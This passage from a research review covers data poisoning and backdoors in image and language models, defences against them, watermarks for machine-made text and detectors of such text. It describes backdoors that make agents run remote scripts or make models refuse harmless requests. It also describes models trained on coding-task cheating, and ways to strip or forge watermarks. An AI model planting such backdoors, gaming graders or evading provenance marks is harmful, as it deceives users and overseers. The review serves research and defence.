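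Other weaknesses concerned the threat model. Flipping the target image left to right cut the success rate of Poison Frogs to 7 percent. This matters for the suitcase example, because a camera would rarely record the suitcase exactly as expected. Some "clean-label" poisons were visibly damaged, including an unrecognizable image of a cat. The papers on transfer learning, in which a victim adapts a pretrained network to new data, had used overlapping data for pretraining and adaptation. The tests of Poison Frogs relied mostly on one pair of classes, frogs and airplanes, and those of Zhu's attack used only ships and frogs. One of the backdoor papers reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10.

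The benchmark fixed these choices by giving every attack the same randomly drawn targets, the same pretrained networks and a limit of ε = 8. Most results average 100 trials. When victim networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the two Maryland attacks, the two backdoor attacks and a newer attack called Bullseye Polytope each succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, while Witches' Brew reached 26 percent. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85 percent of the time when the attacker knew the network and 8.5 percent when the attacker didn't.

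Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the methods posed no practical threat but that some recent ones were concerning. They also showed that the percentage of poisoned data, the field's standard measure of an attacker's budget, was a poor basis for comparing attacks. Even with that percentage fixed at 1 percent, success varied with the size of the dataset, and the pattern differed between attacks.

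### Defences and their cost in accuracy

A simple defence is to alter the training images further. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) tests several methods that developers already used to improve accuracy. *Mixup* averages two images and their labels. *CutMix* pastes a piece of one image onto another, and *cutout* blacks out a piece. *MaxUp* makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The paper compares these methods with DP-SGD, a privacy method that limits each example's influence by clipping gradients and adding noise.

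The table shows how often Witches' Brew succeeded on CIFAR-10, with and without adapting the poisons to the defence.

| Defence | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup with four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
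| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The paper's title overstates how well the defences work against these attacks. The adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60 percent of the time against the defences that barely reduced accuracy, and the most protective defence lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Each success rate comes from only 20 runs, so the 15-point difference between the two attacks against CutMix amounts to three runs. The title is accurate for a simple backdoor with a visible patch. When the attacker had patched every image in one class, CutMix cut the success rate from 100 to 36 percent and raised accuracy from 85 to 94 percent, because it breaks up the patch and makes the network learn what the objects look like. Sleeper Agent, which hides the patch, still succeeded about 70 percent of the time against mixup.

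Adversarial training, which prepares a network to withstand small changes to its inputs, also weakens poisons that consist of small changes. On the CIFAR-10 images that Fowl and colleagues had made useless, it raised accuracy from about 7 to 83 percent, 11.5 points below that of a network trained normally on clean images. The loss is larger on ImageNet, where adversarial training cuts one standard network's accuracy from 76 to 48 percent even without poison.

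Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to defend against poisoning. For every batch, the defender picks some images as temporary targets, poisons the rest to cause errors on those targets, and trains the network to label both groups correctly. An attacker might use 250 optimization steps to make the poisons, but the defender uses five to save time. They reported that the defence withstood adaptive attacks and reduced accuracy less than either DP-SGD or ordinary adversarial training. The defender must choose in advance a limit on how much the images are changed, and an attacker who isn't worried about human inspection can exceed it.

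### Poisoned language models

Poisoning can affect more than image classifiers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey Goldstein wrote with colleagues at several universities, draws on research into backdoors in text classifiers and attacks on federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data.

In 2023, Manli Shu, Goldstein and colleagues introduced AutoPoison, which uses one language model to write poisoned answers for another model's instruction training. A small share of these answers could make the trained model mention a chosen brand or refuse harmless requests while still writing fluently. In 2024, Yuancheng Xu, Goldstein and colleagues introduced Shadowcast, which pairs subtly altered pictures with ordinary-looking captions to poison models that read pictures and text. As few as 50 poisoned examples could make a model misidentify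 a politician or describe junk food as healthy.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute then tested poisoning in pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 generally weren't. In the largest run, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens. This supports the benchmark's criticism of percentages, because the attacker needed no more poison even when the dataset was more than 40 times larger.

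The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complicated as stealing data.

Getting poisoned data into a training set may be easy. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of the roughly 400 million captioned pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for roughly $60. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13 percent of attempts to plant a comment on a web page would get it into the final training data. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 192,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting software.

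Researchers have also planted more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models pretrained on poisoned text and then turned into command-line agents using only clean data. In one experiment, the agent learned from the poisoned text to produce a command that runs a remote script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". With 0.1 percent of the pretraining text poisoned, the model with 4 billion weights did so in 92.7 percent of tests, and larger models were more vulnerable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), explains that a test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command. An agent with only an 8 percent chance of producing it on each attempt would succeed in about 93 percent of tests.

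The attack also used far more poison than the 2025 study. At 0.1 percent, a training set of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Clean training did not reliably remove the backdoor and could increase its success rate. In one run with a rare string as the trigger, the rate was 0.2 percent after pretraining, 22.5 percent after the first stage of clean training and 20 percent after the last.

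Clean data can strengthen a poison in another way. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, all with a prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 7 percent of the time, about as often as before. When they mixed in four times as many clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16 percent. They suggest that the contrast makes the model associate the bad behaviour with the prompt instead of the task. A developer who checks each dataset separately could miss this kind of backdoor.

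### Leaked training data

Training can also expose private or copyrighted data. In federated learning, users send a server gradients instead of their data, but Liam Fowl, Goldstein and colleagues showed in *Robbing the Fed* (2021) that a malicious server can modify the shared model so that even gradients averaged over many examples contain exact copies of users' data. Gowthami Somepalli, Goldstein and colleagues found in 2022 that about 1.9 percent of the images they generated with the image generator Stable Diffusion closely matched a picture in the training data they searched. To reduce copying by language models, Abhimanyu Hans, Goldstein and colleagues introduced the Goldfish loss in 2024. It leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage and is likely to depart from the original wording when it reaches them. After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia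 articles, a model with ordinary training reproduced 84 of them word for word, while a model trained with the Goldfish loss reproduced none.

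## Watermarks and the detection of machine-made text

Someone can misuse a language model without attacking it, by passing off its text as human writing. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's output so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, January 2023) introduced a watermark that requires no retraining. Anyone who knows the rule behind the pattern can check a text for it without running the model.

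### The green list

A watermarked model goes through four steps for each new token:

1. It feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same token.
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ (gamma) of the vocabulary on a *green list* and the rest on a red list.
3. The model adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
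4. It converts the logits to probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the chance of the green word rises from 50 to 88 percent. But if "Obama" has a 99 percent chance of following "Barack", it keeps at least a 93 percent chance even when it is red. The watermark therefore affects word choice mainly where the model has several good options. A simpler version, which bans red tokens, would sometimes make "Obama" impossible.

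The detector repeats the hashing on a finished text and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing about the lists picks a green token with probability γ, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The score

$$z=\frac{\text{green count}-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds this. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. A person would use about 9 green tokens, but the text had 28, so z = 19/√6.75, or about 7.3. (The paper prints 7.4.) Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, using a bell-curve approximation that is poor for such extreme counts. The exact binomial probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 20 billion.

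The main test used about 500 passages of 200 tokens, written by a small open model with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The detector flagged a text when z exceeded 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens. It caught 98.4 percent of the watermarked passages. In theory it should flag only 3 in 100,000 human texts. It flagged none in the test, but about 500 texts are far too few to check such a low rate. With δ = 1 it caught only 76.7 percent of the watermarked passages. Raising δ makes the watermark easier to detect but can distort the text.

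Nearly all the passages the detector missed were predictable. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the most predictable quarter of passages, it detected all the rest. A model has little choice of words when it repeats text from its training data or fills in a template, such as a list of dates and times, and the same is true of much computer code. In these cases a person and a model may write exactly the same text, and no detector could tell the two apart.

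Repeated phrases can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

A few edits do not remove the watermark from a long text. Changing a token can turn both that token and the next one red, because the next token's list depends on it. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in an all-green text of 1,000, at least 600 tokens stay green, and with γ = 0.5 the score is still at least 6.3.

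### The dispute over reliable detection

Two months later another Maryland group, which included Soheil Feizi, argued that reliable detection would become harder as models improved. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, measured a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They proved that for any detector

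$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of human and machine text differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68.

The theorem is not in dispute, but the argument also assumes that better models write text closer to human text. The evidence for this assumption came from artificial data and from versions of GPT-2, an old model, with the text greatly simplified so that the distance from human text could be estimated. Sadasivan and colleagues also acknowledged that the bound can be close to 1 for a watermarked model, because a watermark deliberately moves machine text away from human text.

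In April a third Maryland group, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one sample, such as all the posts from a social media account. Suppose some habit of phrasing appears in 55 percent of a model's posts and 45 percent of people's. Checking one post for it gives an AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. Counting it over 100 posts gives about 0.92, and over 400 posts more than 0.99. In general, if the distance between the two distributions is halved, the detector needs about four times as many samples. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that Geiping wrote with several of the same researchers, also called the impossibility argument too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the texts.

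The reply works well for bot accounts but less well for a single school essay. The simplest version also assumes that all the samples come from one source, which is false if someone mixes their own posts with a model's.

Both sides also ran experiments on paraphrasing. Sadasivan and colleagues had another model rewrite watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times. With the detector set to flag 1 percent of human-written text, its detection rate fell from 99.3 to 9.7 percent. Human raters gave most of the rewritten passages high marks for grammar and keeping the content.

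In June, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argued that paraphrasing weakens a watermark without erasing it, because a rewrite usually keeps some phrases of the original. If green tokens are still more common than chance by a fraction ε, the detector reaches a score of z after about

$$T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

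tokens. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, a paraphrase with 35 percent green tokens instead of 25 needs 300 tokens, and one with 30 percent needs 1,200.

Goldstein and his coauthors paid 14 graduate students to remove the watermark from passages by rewriting them, with gift certificates for the best rewrites. The students did better than the two paraphrasing models, but the detector still caught their versions after about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. On machine paraphrases of 600-token passages, the detector still had an AUROC above 0.9.

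These results are compatible with those of Sadasivan and colleagues, who used shorter passages and rewrote them repeatedly. A watermark can survive one rewrite of a long text, but someone who keeps rewriting a short text can probably remove it.

An attacker may also forge the watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a person could learn enough about the green lists to write text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich reported that an attacker could forge or strip several leading watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80 percent. Forgery may do more harm than removal, because someone could use it to frame an innocent writer or to make a company's model appear to have written something offensive.

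### Images, stolen models and harm reduction

In 2023, Yuxin Wen, Goldstein and colleagues also introduced Tree-Ring, a watermark for images made by diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the starting noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the rings. The rings can still be detected after many ordinary edits, including crops and rotations.

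Later that year Feizi and his colleagues tested image watermarks and found they could remove or fake them. "We broke all of them," he said in an October 2023 *Wired* article, which TRAILS reposted as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. Goldstein did not dispute that skilled attackers would succeed. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he said. He described watermarking as a form of harm reduction that could catch less sophisticated fakes.

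Evidence that watermarks can be removed has since become stronger. In 2024 Goldstein helped organise "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which teams tried to remove invisible watermarks from pictures without spoiling the pictures. The winners removed about 96 percent of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. Goldstein already assumes that experts will defeat watermarks, so this doesn't refute his position, but it weakens his case if experts turn their methods into tools that anyone can use. The *Wired* article had already quoted the co-founder of a company that sells help with evading AI detectors.

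Goldstein, Kirchenbauer and their co-authors also wrote in June 2023 that the benefit of detection depends on the setting. They argued that a false accusation is serious in a classroom, while even a correct detection has "only minuscule benefits to the learning experience of students". They thought a social media platform could tolerate more errors if it used a watermark as one of several signals for finding spam and fake news.

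A watermark can also help a developer prove that someone has stolen a model. In 2022, Arpit Bansal, Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures. This backdoor serves as the watermark, and they proved that it survives any change to the network's weights below a certain total size. The guarantee no longer applies if a thief retrains the model enough to exceed that limit.

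### Binoculars and other detectors

Watermarks work only if the developer cooperates. A detector that has only the text can use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. But an unusual prompt can make this method fail. A chatbot's paragraph about a capybara that is an astrophysicist has high perplexity because few texts put those words together, and a detector without access to the prompt may classify it as human-written.

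Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, corrected for this by comparing the text with what a model would probably have written in its place. Their detector, Binoculars, runs two closely related models on the text. One supplies the ordinary perplexity. The two together supply the *cross-perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected one model's predictions are to the other at each point in the text. The score is

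$$B=\frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}}.$$

A strange topic raises both numbers, so much of its effect cancels out. Human text scores around 1, and Binoculars labels anything below about 0.9 as machine-made. The capybara paragraph had a higher perplexity than the average human text but scored only 0.73.

Without any training on ChatGPT's output, Binoculars caught more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's text in news, creative writing and student essays, while wrongly flagging 1 human text in 10,000. It was also 99.67 percent accurate on essays by people learning English, whose writing some earlier detectors had wrongly flagged about half the time or more. It does flag texts that models have memorised, including the US Constitution, which was one of three it flagged among the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. They did not claim that it would catch text that someone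 had altered to avoid detection.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set Binoculars to flag 1 percent of human text, a hundred times the rate in the original tests. It still caught only 72.7 percent of machine-written English on RAID, a benchmark of text from many models. It caught 34.1 percent of texts that people wrote with a model, and 15.1 percent of machine text in other languages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Binoculars below three commercial detectors and another open detector.

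Detectors trained on labelled examples have done better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 passages. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse on medium and long passages, and still worked well after a "humanizer" tool rewrote the text to avoid detection.

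By late 2026, general-purpose models could also detect machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and a plain prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram's latest version also caught 97 percent and flagged no human texts. One author works for Pangram's developer.

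These results count against the prediction that better models would soon make detection hopeless. Current chatbots have recognisable habits of style, so their ordinary output still differs somewhat from human writing. The theorem still applies when someone trains a model to imitate a particular person closely enough, a case these tests did not cover.

Low error rates on benchmarks may not hold elsewhere. Visokay and colleagues also used an open version of Pangram, set to flag 1 percent of human text. On English web pages from before 2022, when almost no machine text existed, it flagged 4.5 percent. They could correct for this because they were estimating a total, but a teacher judging a single essay can't. They combined the open Pangram model with Binoculars, whose mistakes on human text were unrelated to Pangram's, and estimated that by August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages contained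 text that AI had written or edited.

### Text watermarks in 2026

Sadasivan and colleagues objected in 2023 that a watermark on one company's model achieves little if cheaters can switch to another's. Goldstein discussed the political and economic incentives for companies to adopt watermarks on the TWIML podcast in March of that year. The European Union has since created a legal incentive. Its AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated text since 2 August 2026, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. The duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated is narrower. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, it generally covers only published text that informs the public on certain topics, and it doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

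Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first major AI company to comply. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. About 190 organisations, including several other major developers, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking.

SynthID-Text affects the model's choices differently from the green list. A model normally uses random numbers to pick among likely words. SynthID-Text replaces these with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding words. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the method as a tournament. The model draws several candidate words from its usual probabilities, and the key gives each candidate a 0 or a 1 in every round. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. The detector checks whether the chosen words have more 1s than chance would produce.

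Suppose a model would write "grey" 80 percent of the time and "overcast" 20 percent. With one round and two candidates, "grey" wins 96 percent of the time if the key favours it, 64 percent if the key favours "overcast", and 80 percent if they tie. Ties are twice as common as either other case, so the average is still exactly 80 percent. A green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 would lower the average to about 73 percent, because it helps the rarer word more than the common one. This is why Anthropic can say that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness. The company reports no effect on quality in its own tests.

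The practical limits are much the same as in 2023. Claude's watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, and a complete rewrite removes it. It also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 marked models, but the watermark may be unreliable for six older ones if a user changes the settings that control randomness. Only approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools, can use the detector.

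Other people can only look for indirect signs of the watermark, and Desyatirikov's audit of Claude showed how hard this is. It began with a published test in which a model copies a phrase ending in a string of digits and then chooses one of four words. If a watermark is present, the digits should influence the choice. The test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten set-ups, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked.

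Experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked when the words before it have already appeared, which avoids the problem of repeated phrases. If the software also counts words in the prompt, the copied digits are a repeat, so the watermark is switched off where the test is applied.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to write out a new 40-digit number. The final digit now strongly influenced Fable's choices. The average share of its favourite word varied by 0.57 between digits, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

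Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, and Desyatirikov tested them again in November. Sonnet 5's variation rose from 0.12 to 0.47, in a pattern much like Fable's and without any refusals. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no variation. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but an open model without one varied by as much as 0.59 in the same test. Only Anthropic's detector could show whether Fable's text carries the watermark, and even that would not prove that the watermark caused the variation.
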